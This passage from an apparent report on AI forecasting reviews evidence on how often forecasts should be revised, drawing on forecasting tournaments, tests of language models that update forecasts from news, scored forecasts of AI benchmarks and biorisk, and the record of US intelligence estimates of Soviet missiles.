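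Even "frequent" updaters did not update very often. In a statistical model that held other habits constant, someone who made 1.1 forecasts per question would score 0.39, and someone who made 2.8 would score 0.33 (lower is better). Questions stayed open for 110 days on average, so this is roughly the difference between one forecast every 100 days and one every 40. We can therefore learn a lot from the data about how much accuracy people lose by making a forecast and forgetting it, but very little about whether daily revision beats weekly revision.

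The benefit of updating more often may diminish. Atanasov and colleagues repeated the analysis on 175 superforecasters, who made 5.1 forecasts per question, or about one every three weeks. The link between frequency and accuracy was a third weaker in this group, and with so few people it could have been due to chance. The link between small revisions and accuracy was as strong as before.

### Does updating cause accuracy?

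None of these studies randomly assigned forecasters to revise weekly or monthly. Careful people may revise often and also forecast well for other reasons.

Frequent updaters' first forecasts on a question were no better than anyone else's, but their last forecasts were much better. This is the best evidence against general talent as the explanation for their scores, because talent should have put them ahead from the start. Their advantage seems to come from what they did as news arrived.

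Frequent updaters logged in more often and clicked on more links to news stories, so they probably read a good deal. Their revisions resulted from that work, and I would expect little benefit from a rule that made people enter a new forecast every week whether or not they had learned anything.

Forecasters who made small revisions had better first forecasts, so they had less to correct later. Atanasov and colleagues tested whether small revisions themselves helped by recalculating everyone's forecasts with each revision made smaller or larger. Shrinking revisions by up to 30% made final forecasts as much as 4% worse, while enlarging revisions by 20% to 30% made final forecasts 0.3% better. Advising forecasters to make smaller revisions would therefore probably have made their forecasts worse, and the researchers warn against reading their results as support for that advice.

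The training experiment gives stronger evidence about cause and effect. Trained people made 12% smaller revisions and revised 15% more often, though the second difference could be due to chance. The researchers estimate that smaller revisions account for 29% of training's benefit and more frequent ones for 17%, though the margin of error for the second figure includes zero. Both estimates call for caution because the experiment randomly assigned only the training, not the size or frequency of revisions. Training taught people to start from base rates, the frequencies of similar past events. That could have improved their first forecasts, which would make later revisions smaller even if making smaller revisions did not itself improve accuracy.

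### How accuracy falls with distance

Every group in the second-year table did worse further from the deadline. Untrained people working alone scored 0.26 in a question's last week and 0.46 in its first week, where lower is better. Spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers would have scored about 0.53 across the tournament's questions, so a few months before the deadline these forecasters did only a little better than that. When people gave a forecast of 100% in the first fifth of a question's life, they were right about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% in the last fifth.

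Superforecasters scored 0.25 in the first week, about the same as trained people working alone scored in the last week. The comparison is rough because people chose which questions to answer, but it suggests that the best forecasters were about as accurate three months ahead as ordinary ones were a few days ahead.

The developer in the earlier example needed to forecast nine months ahead, much further than the typical tournament question. None of the 199 questions in the first two years stayed open longer than 418 days. For longer horizons, Mellers and colleagues point to Tetlock's earlier research, in which experts in 1988 forecast political events up to five years ahead. The experts often struggled to beat simple statistical models or even chance. They didn't have the tournament's training and teams, so the result doesn't show how well today's best methods would do over five years.

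Questions that take years to resolve also give forecasters less chance to learn. Forecasters in the 2015 analysis attempted an average of 121 questions over two years and saw their scores as questions closed. Someone forecasting what AI will do in three years gets no final score until then. They can practise on shorter-term questions, such as whether a model will pass a particular test by June, but what they learn may not carry over to longer-term ones.

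Tournament scores also averaged accuracy over the whole life of a question, so a sharp revision in the last few weeks could still improve a forecaster's score considerably. But that revision would come too late for safeguards that take a long time to prepare.

### AI systems as rolling forecasters

People in the tournament revised their forecasts about once per question, probably in part because revising takes work. An AI system could reread the news and reconsider hundreds of forecasts every day. This would spare people much of the work that makes rolling revision impractical, provided that the system responds sensibly to what it reads.

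*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) tested this with 1,613 pairs of questions and news items. The questions came from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts. Each model gave a probability before and after reading a relevant headline, and the researchers compared the change with the change in the Metaculus crowd's forecast.

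The best model changed its forecast in the same direction as the crowd, or left it unchanged when the crowd did, only 35% of the time. Models also tended to change their forecasts too little. When the researchers asked only whether the news should raise the forecast, lower it or leave it unchanged, the best model agreed with the crowd 49% of the time. Agreement fell to 44% when they gave it all the news since the question opened instead of just the latest item.

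These were small open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, so their failures may be weak evidence about leading systems. The crowd is also an imperfect standard, because it may have been reacting to news other than the headline the model saw.

*FUTURESIM* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) tested much stronger systems over a longer period. Its simulation replayed the news one day at a time while AI agents forecast the answers to 330 questions about events between January and March 2026, after the models' training data ended. Each day an agent could search the articles published so far, see the answers to questions that had closed, and revise any forecast. Agents had to come up with the possible answers themselves, which is harder than answering yes-or-no questions.

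OpenAI's GPT 5.5 did best, with its top answer correct about 25% of the time by the end. The open-weight models, which anyone can download, scored worse on a version of the Brier score than they would have by making no forecasts. In early runs, DeepSeek and Qwen models submitted forecasts on the first day, then moved through the remaining days with barely any revisions until the researchers added instructions encouraging them to update.

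The simulation also allowed experiments that would be hard to run on people. When the researchers stopped new articles from arriving, GPT 5.5's final accuracy fell from 24.8% to 17.9%, which is direct evidence that fresh information improved its forecasts. But when they asked it each question from scratch, one day before the answer came out, its accuracy was 31.2%. Revising day by day therefore achieved only about half the improvement the new information made possible.

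Part of the shortfall may come from divided attention, since the from-scratch test gave the agent one question at a time. Another experiment points to anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to an earlier number. The researchers started every agent from the weakest model's first forecasts. None improved enough to score better than making no forecast, though some had done so when starting from their own first forecasts. Agents also sometimes treated their own earlier notes as established fact, but they did even worse without memory.

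An organisation that uses AI for rolling forecasts could guard against this by regularly asking a fresh copy of the system the same questions without showing it the old answers. A large gap between the two forecasts would be a reason for a person to investigate. The copies should work separately, because when Goel and colleagues showed three copies of one model their combined forecast, the copies' answers became more alike.

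Neither study measured AI systems against superforecasters, but Goel and colleagues compared a few of GPT 5.5's forecasts with prices on Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. The model was ahead of the market on the Super Bowl and a Portuguese election, behind on the Grammy awards and a British parliamentary seat, and slightly slow on who would become Nepal's prime minister. These are too few questions to show which is better overall, and the researchers regard the models' scores as a lower bound on what they could do with better tools.

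### How far the results carry over to AI capabilities

Atanasov and colleagues report that 73% of tournament questions involved a deadline and ended with the status quo intact. On such questions, a forecaster does well by lowering the probability of change a little every week or two as the deadline approaches. This matches the small, frequent revisions that the study found among accurate forecasters.

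On the remaining questions, the link between small revisions and accuracy was only about a third as strong as before and could have been due to chance. The link between frequent revisions and accuracy was nearly as strong as before. This analysis had far fewer forecasters, so it doesn't prove that small revisions stop helping when the world changes. Still, AI capabilities have changed quickly, and a forecaster who learned in the tournament to expect the status quo could be slow to predict the next change.

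One tournament question shows how this can go wrong even for careful people. It asked in September 2011 whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, in line with how often such clashes had happened before, and gradually lowered their forecasts. On December 11, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams averaged a poor score of 1.44, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. Mellers and colleagues treat this as an unavoidable surprise, and the low forecasts may well have been reasonable. But for a safety planner, one such miss could matter more than many correct forecasts that nothing would happen.

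Atanasov and colleagues caution that their findings may not hold where news comes in a few highly informative steps, as it does in clinical drug trials. The release of a much stronger AI model is news of this kind, and the right response may be one large revision to the forecast.

Tournament questions also had clear answers. One was about a "significant" outbreak of H5N1 bird flu in China, defined as at least 20 infections and five casualties. Capability thresholds often lack definitions this precise, so people who forecast them may not get the reliable feedback that tournament participants had.

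Finally, the participants had little at stake. They received a fixed payment regardless of accuracy, and the best got a place on a leaderboard. Mellers and colleagues contrast this with intelligence analysts, who come under pressure to raise more alarms after a missed attack and fewer after a false warning. The researchers suggest that intelligence agencies publicly commit to tracking accuracy over the long run, so that analysts are held accountable for their whole record instead of their latest mistake. People forecasting their own company's models face a different pressure, since a higher forecast could delay a product.

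## How forecasts of AI progress have scored against events

Forecasts about AI now have a short track record. Some forecasters made their predictions once, while others repeat them every year or month, or keep revising a single model. These projects also differ in who took part and how far ahead they looked, so one project's better score doesn't prove that its update schedule was better.

### A single forecast from 2022

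In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about threats to humanity, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. When the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reported on their short-term accuracy, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

Four of these questions concerned hard tests for AI. Three covered MATH, a set of competition math problems; MMLU, the 57-subject exam described earlier; and QuALITY, which tests comprehension of long texts. The fourth was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

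| Test | Probability experts gave to the actual result | Probability superforecasters gave |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. A 2.3% forecast for an event that happens gets a Brier score of 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible score.

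Forecasters in the same tournament underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in some climate technologies. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Superforecasters predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts predicted 0.60 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so they were more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

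Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The algorithms did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts greatly improved accuracy, but the median still didn't beat the algorithm that extended the trend.

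The forecasters did not revise their 2022 forecasts. GPT-4 scored high on MMLU in 2023, so even one revision that year would probably have removed much of the error on the MMLU question.

### The virology forecast

Revising a forecast helps less when nobody has measured what current models can do. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a study for the Forecasting Research Institute, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. They also estimated how much particular AI capabilities would raise that risk, and when each capability would arrive.

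The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey in which experts forecast several AI capabilities, including matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but the paper reports that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. The median expert put the risk of an epidemic in 2028 at 0.3%, or 1.5% if a test in early 2026 found that AI had matched the best team.

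The test comes from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. Its 322 questions describe a laboratory problem, often with a picture, and ask what went wrong or what to do next. SecureBio removed any question that a non-expert could answer by searching the web. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their own specialties. o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions each of them answered.

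Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median virologist, and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than three-quarters of virologists. SecureBio itself was surprised to find that AI had begun to overtake experts a year earlier.

Matching the best team is harder than beating the median virologist, so the participants may have been right that no model could do it when they answered. But they expected it to take more than five years, and it took only months. Their forecast was already out of date when they made it because they were mistaken about what existing models could do. Surveying them again every month would not have fixed this until somebody gave the models the test.

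The error also affected the study's main estimate. By the experts' own estimates, accounting for the missing test result made the risk five times higher. A government that read "0.3%" and "after 2030" could reasonably have postponed the safeguards the experts thought would work. In a scenario where AI lets half of non-experts make influenza virus, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

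A high score on a troubleshooting test doesn't mean a beginner can use the model to do laboratory work, and forecasters made the opposite mistake when they predicted whether beginners could. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus AI models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. Before the results came in, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people how many novices would complete all three tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

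| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The difference between the two groups of novices could have been due to chance, so the trial gave no evidence that AI had helped. The virologists, who knew the work best, made the least accurate forecasts, though there were only 17 of them. The forecasters hardly had to look ahead, because the trial was already under way with existing models.

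Three months later, 65 of the respondents answered again, this time knowing the results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the estimates were much closer together than before.

### Yearly forecasts

AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, runs a survey in which people predict how AI will develop over the coming year. The 2025 survey drew 421 forecasters, mostly through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. Nearly three-quarters had some professional or academic experience of AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI, a research group, helped analyse the results.

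| Question | Level when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
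| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were much more accurate than those from 2022. Two were almost exact, one was too high and two were too low. The least accurate was for Cybench, where the score rose 47 points and the median forecaster had expected 27. Some forecasters had reasoned that companies would avoid publishing high scores because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny, so they were predicting what companies would disclose as well as what models could do.

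The benchmark results are less exact than they look. The RE-Bench figure comes from one model on five of the seven tasks, and other models might have done better. Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis.

Revenue grew much faster than expected, but part of the forecast error came from an outdated starting point. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion relied on an August 2024 number for OpenAI, and by the end of that year the total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point, closing roughly 40% of the gap between forecast and actual revenue. The rest of the gap arose because revenue grew nearly fivefold.

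The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, 65% that the model autonomy rating would do the same, and 30% that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high. Epoch AI judged that all three happened. The forecasts' average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, though three questions are far too few to judge the forecasters' accuracy. A fourth question, on persuasion, was never resolved because OpenAI removed the category.

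Many forecasters had doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help with weapons. Their forecast of the rating was poor, because Epoch AI judged that GPT-5.2 seemed to meet OpenAI's standard for such help. The same doubts would have led to a good forecast of the Active Site trial, which had found no significant benefit from mid-2025 models. Someone using a forecast to judge real-world harm therefore needs to check whether it predicts a rating or a trial result.

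The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, which its publisher grades a year later. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, the publisher graded 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. The hit rate is a weak measure of forecasting skill because the publisher chooses how difficult its predictions are.

AI Digest's survey questions for 2026 are still open. In January, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that helped with the survey, invited people to take part and listed the topics as benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and "uplift", which here means how much AI speeds up people's work.

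### A monthly panel

Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also run a panel that answers a new survey every month, and plans to continue for three years. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. The institute's *Wave 2* (2025) drew 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts included computer scientists, economists, people from industry and staff of policy think tanks.

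AI progress has quickly overtaken some of the panel's forecasts. Between November 20 and December 20, 2025, the panel predicted the best score AI would achieve on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% within weeks of the survey closing.

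The jump was less dramatic than it sounds, because the set had only 15 problems, as a commenter on the Institute's post pointed out. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five, a third of the set. Still, the median expert had not expected AI to reach that share until 2030, though a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by then.

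The next spring, AI nearly reached another of the panel's forecasts more than seven months early. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's predictions of METR's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert needs for the software tasks that a model completes with 80% success. The record stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The rise from 1.5 hours was more than four-fifths of the increase the median expert had expected by the end of the year.

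The same survey also covered artificial general intelligence. It defined this as a commercial system that beats 90th-percentile professionals at nearly all economically useful non-physical work, in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert's date was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047.

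The experts gave it an 80% chance of happening at all and, if it does, an even chance of coming by 2050, so the overall chance by 2050 is only about 40%, not 50%. They also gave it a 25% chance of coming by 2039 if it happens at all, which a planner who remembers only "2050" would miss.

Frequent surveys also create more chances to misreport the results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* needed a correction because panelists had predicted how the panel would later judge the pace of progress, rather than giving the probability of that pace. Good Judgment, the company that manages the main pool of superforecasters, later objected to the word "bullish" as a description of their views on when AI would beat them at forecasting. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) argued that the full survey differed greatly from its summary. AI has since caught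 up, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. If its performance carries over to questions about AI capabilities, organisations could use AI to revise those forecasts much more often and cheaply than a human panel can.

### A model under constant revision

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario running from 2025 through 2027 in which AI takes over much of AI development. Unlike the larger panels, its forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. They graded their own predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a year of the scenario takes about 18 months.

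One error in *AI 2027* was a starting point that was too high, the opposite of the error in the virology study. The forecast came out before a METR study found that AI tools had slowed programmers down. The AI Futures Project later concluded that it had overestimated how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025. Its estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the start of the year.

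*A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* (2026) shows that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the researchers behind the scenario, moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier in 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, moved the dates slightly earlier again. The original model used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute it would take to build an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers. The August update added evidence from revenue and from how much AI speeds up work. On November 10 the AI Futures Project announced that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, looked likely in 2027 after all.

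These changes make it hard to say whether revising helped. In early 2026, the later dates looked like a sensible correction to a scenario that was too fast. If an intelligence explosion begins in 2027, the original scenario will have been closer, and the later dates will have set back anyone who planned around them. If it doesn't, the November revision will look like an over-reaction.

The group aims to revise its forecasts regularly, but its "Q2" update came out halfway through the third quarter because staff were finishing other publications and rebuilding the model. It rushed out the November update because staff thought the news was urgent.

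A published forecast can change without any forecaster changing their mind. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, complained that news articles had made substantial errors about their revisions. To reduce the confusion, they changed their online model to start with Kokotajlo's assumptions instead of Lifland's.

### Whether repetition improved accuracy

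In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, members of the forecasting panel rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most individuals barely changed their ratings, but about 15% went up by more than a point and 11% went down by more than that.

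There is no evidence yet that these revisions made the panel more accurate. Nobody can score the 2040 question for many years. Of the two short-term forecasts, the one for programming problems was too low, and the one for METR's time horizon runs to the end of 2026. The superforecasters did move closer to the experts, but that is useful only if both groups are moving towards the right answer.

Broader surveys have the same limitation. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey in which AI researchers' median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey from the year before. They also note that rewording a question can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. Still, surveys, prediction markets and models have consistently moved towards earlier dates, which suggests that older forecasts were too slow, though the same few surprises may explain all of these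 shifts.

Few records could show whether forecasters improve with practice, and Sarma and colleagues count the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's weaknesses. In 2021, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned an early set of forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks on June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. He reviewed them in *AI forecasting two years in*. The set gives at most sixteen results, too few to establish that forecasters learn from experience.

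A better test would ask the same panel every six months to predict the best score on each of a fixed set of benchmarks a year later, and compare its forecasts with a simple extension of the trend. If the panel's advantage over the trend grew, its members would be learning. If it didn't, an organisation could get similar results more cheaply by updating the trend line.

### Insiders and outsiders

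In Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026), 91% of the company's staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so the gap seems to come mostly from different expectations about the pace of progress. In the virology study, by contrast, participants misjudged what AI could already do.

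Staff at AI companies see unreleased models and internal results, which could make them better forecasters. They also have careers and often money invested in their company's success, and people who expect little from AI are less likely to join. The scored forecasts don't show which influence is stronger. AI experts did better than superforecasters on the 2022 benchmark questions, but virologists did worse than superforecasters on the laboratory trial. *AI 2027*, written by people who follow the field closely, predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred.

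Nobody can score Anthropic's comparison yet. A clear discovery could settle the question early, but a "no" couldn't be confirmed until the end of 2030. Even then, judges would have to agree on what counts as Nobel-level, and on whether AI could be "capable" of such a discovery without having made one. The figures are also shares of people, so 91% doesn't mean that staff put the chance at 91%. Someone who thinks the chance is 55% and someone who thinks it is 99% could both answer yes, and the result alone wouldn't show which of them was better calibrated.

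Anthropic could get earlier evidence by asking both groups for probabilities on questions that resolve within a year, but a better score on those questions would be weak evidence about 2030. In the 2022 tournament, short-term accuracy barely correlated with people's views on long-term risks. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to outperform humans at everything by 2030 scored about as well on their 2025 forecasts as people who expected it later.

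## What the record of intelligence estimates shows

There are only a few years of results to compare AI forecasts against, but US intelligence agencies have forecast foreign weapons since the 1940s, often revising the same forecast every year. The government has declassified enough of these forecasts for historians to compare them with what happened.

### Daily reports, warnings and formal estimates

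Intelligence services work on several schedules at once. Staff who handle current intelligence pass on news as it arrives. Warning staff watch a list of indicators, such as signs that an army is mobilising, and alert officials when the indicators change. Estimators write longer judgements about where events are heading, either on a regular cycle or when an official asks. Sherman Kent, who led the office at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) that drafted the estimates, wrote in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964) that the US produced about ten thousand current intelligence items and 50 to 80 estimates a year in the early 1960s.

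Warning can come too late for slow preparations. A review that the CIA later released found that analysts gave at least ten days' notice that the Soviet Union was prepared to invade Afghanistan in December 1979, though they couldn't forecast the exact date or the size of the force. Ten days is long enough to prepare a diplomatic response, but a government that needs a year to prepare also needs an estimate made much earlier.

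The most formal US intelligence product is the National Intelligence Estimate. Senior officials, military leaders and the chairs of congressional committees can request one (Council on Foreign Relations, *National Intelligence Estimates*), and the Director of National Intelligence authorises it. The National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts under the Director, then circulates terms of reference that set the questions, assign the drafting and fix the schedule. One or more analysts write a draft. Senior officials from all the intelligence agencies review it together, which can take a long time, and the heads of the relevant agencies consider the final text (Congressional Research Service, *Intelligence Estimates*, 2010). Any agency can record a dissent.

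An estimate stands until somebody replaces it or sends its readers a supplement, called a memorandum to holders. Kent's board began each working day by asking whether the news required a revision. It revised an estimate only if the subject was important at the time and the new evidence was firm and pointed to a significant change. The board wouldn't normally reopen an estimate to change a "probably" to an "almost certainly". Kent feared that with looser criteria the estimators would be revising almost daily.

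### Forecasting Soviet missiles

US estimates of Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), land-based missiles that could reach the United States, are the closest historical match to a recurring forecast of AI capabilities. They appeared almost every year and usually looked at least five years ahead. In *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, Raymond Garthoff, who had worked on such estimates at the CIA, compares them with the forces the Soviet Union actually built. His CIA work makes him well informed but not neutral.

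Between October 1954 and March 1957, estimators expected the first Soviet ICBMs to become operational in 1960 or 1961, and the actual date was 1961. But in August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an ICBM, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In what Garthoff calls a somewhat panicked reaction, the estimators replaced their accurate forecast with a less accurate one of 1958 or 1959.

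The estimators also expected far too many Soviet missiles. The supposed Soviet lead, known as the "missile gap", became an issue in American politics. It ended in 1961, when satellite photographs showed only a handful of ICBMs in place. In June of that year the estimators had forecast up to 400 missiles. They issued a much lower forecast in September rather than wait for the next annual edition.

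Within two years, their long-range forecasts were too low.

| Date of estimate | Forecast number of ICBMs | Forecast for | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | up to 500 | mid-1961 | 4 |
| June 1961 | up to 400 | mid-1964 | about 200 |
| October 1963 | 400–700 | 1969 | 858 |
| October 1964 | 400–700 | mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | 500–1,000 | mid-1975 | 1,601 |
| October 1966 | 800–1,200 | mid-1976 | 1,601 |

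In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter compared forecasts with later deployments and argued that US agencies had consistently underestimated Soviet strength. A former adviser to President Eisenhower replied in The New York Review of Books that the opposite was true, because the Soviet threat had rarely exceeded the agencies' worst case.

Wohlstetter's claim fits the ICBM forecasts of the mid-1960s, when the actual number exceeded the top of the range in every row of the table, but not the forecasts of the 1950s. The missile gap was one overestimate from that decade. Another came in 1955–57, when estimators projected 700 to 800 Soviet heavy bombers. The Soviet Union never fielded more than 150, plus about 50 that it used as refuelling tankers. In the late 1960s, estimators also forecast up to 7,000 Soviet launchers for shooting down missiles, before a treaty limited each country to far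 fewer. Whether the claim holds therefore depends on which years and weapons a critic counts. A planner gains more from knowing that the errors lasted for years in one direction and then reversed.

### Why yearly revision did not remove the error

With each new edition, the estimators corrected their near-term forecasts, but their long-term forecasts were still wrong. The October 1963 estimate was accurate for 1963 through 1965, and the 1966 estimate was also accurate for its first years. Estimators could see silos under construction, so they knew roughly how many missiles would soon be ready. For later years, they had to guess how many the Soviet leaders wanted.

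The estimators assumed that the Soviet Union wanted only enough missiles to deter an attack. In 1964 they wrote that they did not believe it would try to match the American total, and they repeated this judgement for the next four years. They could update their numbers from the annual count of silos without reconsidering the assumption. In October 1964 they kept the previous year's range of 400 to 700 and moved the date from 1969 to 1970. Garthoff finds the assumption hard to understand, since the United States also wanted deterrence and had chosen to build more than a thousand ICBMs.

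Forecasts of the shorter-range missiles facing Europe and Asia followed a similar pattern. In 1960 estimators expected the Soviet Union to deploy 250 launchers and stop. They raised their forecast to 275–300 in June 1961, 350–450 that September, 550–650 in July 1962 and 700–750 in March 1963. The last forecast was right, as the actual total was 709, but by then about 675 launchers were finished or under construction. Four increases in 21 months is the kind of gradual revision that Nordhaus found among economic forecasters. A reader would have done better to extend the trend in the revisions than to trust the latest number.

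Estimators eventually recognised the buildup and then made the opposite mistake. *Intelligence Forecasts of Soviet Intercontinental Attack Forces* (1989), an internal CIA evaluation, found that every estimate from 1974 through 1986 substantially overestimated how fast the Soviet Union would replace old weapons with new ones. In 1975, for example, estimators expected it to replace over 90% of its missiles and bombers within ten years, but it replaced less than 60%. One reason was that analysts had used the buildup of the late 1960s as a guide to later deployment rates, but the Soviet Union never built missiles that fast again.

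The evaluation explains how yearly revision can prolong an error. Analysts compared each projection with the previous year's and made a small adjustment, which hid the trend in their mistakes. Thirteen years of errors in the same direction should be obvious when the projections are put side by side. The evaluators recommended checking the latest projection against all those of the previous ten years and publishing the results in the annual estimate. An AI developer could easily do the same with its capability forecasts.

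A check of a past forecast has to cover its parts as well as its total. In the mid-1970s, intelligence estimates gave a correct range for the number of Soviet nuclear warheads, but only because two errors cancelled out. Analysts expected about half as many warheads on each submarine-launched missile as the Soviet Union deployed, but they overestimated how quickly missiles with multiple warheads would replace older ones.

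Forecasts of the number of Soviet missiles and bombers became accurate in the 1970s, in large part because the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks led to a 1972 agreement that capped the number of launchers. Estimators no longer had to guess how many launchers the Soviet leaders wanted, as long as they assumed that the leaders would respect the cap.

### A rival team of forecasters

Giving the same evidence to different people is one way to challenge an assumption that survives every revision. The CIA tried this in 1976, after members of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board complained that the estimates were too complacent. An outside panel, Team B, received the same classified data as the official estimators and wrote a competing assessment.

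Team B described its task as determining whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious and threatening than the official estimators thought (reprinted in the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives*, 2025). That differs from finding out what the Soviet aims were. The panel also chose to describe what Soviet leaders were striving for without assessing their chances of success, which made much of its report impossible to score.

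Team B's claims that could be checked were mostly wrong. It expected the Soviet Union to have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but the actual number was 235. It also expected a mobile missile-defence system that never appeared. It saw no sign that economic problems were restraining the Soviet military, although Soviet leaders had just cut back the rate of military spending and would not increase it for nine years. Garthoff concludes that virtually all of the panel's criticisms were wrong. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* supports part of this conclusion. It finds, using evidence from Soviet archives, that US estimates had substantially overstated the accuracy of Soviet missiles.

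When Team B pushed for higher forecasts of Soviet modernisation in 1976, the official ones were already too high. The panel was correcting an error that the official estimators no longer made. Its defenders can point out that the estimators had been badly wrong in the 1960s. *The Track Record in Strategic Estimating*, an internal CIA review from February 1976, admitted that the estimates of that period had failed to convey how determined the Soviet Union was to build up its forces.

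The result is weak evidence against rival teams in general, because this team's members were known for their hard-line views. A fairer trial would choose members with varied opinions and have both teams give probabilities for the same questions. Scoring the forecasts after a few years would show which team had better judgement.

### Cuba, Iraq and Iran

On September 19, 1962, the US intelligence agencies approved an estimate that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba. Twenty-five days later, on October 14, an American spy plane photographed missile sites there.

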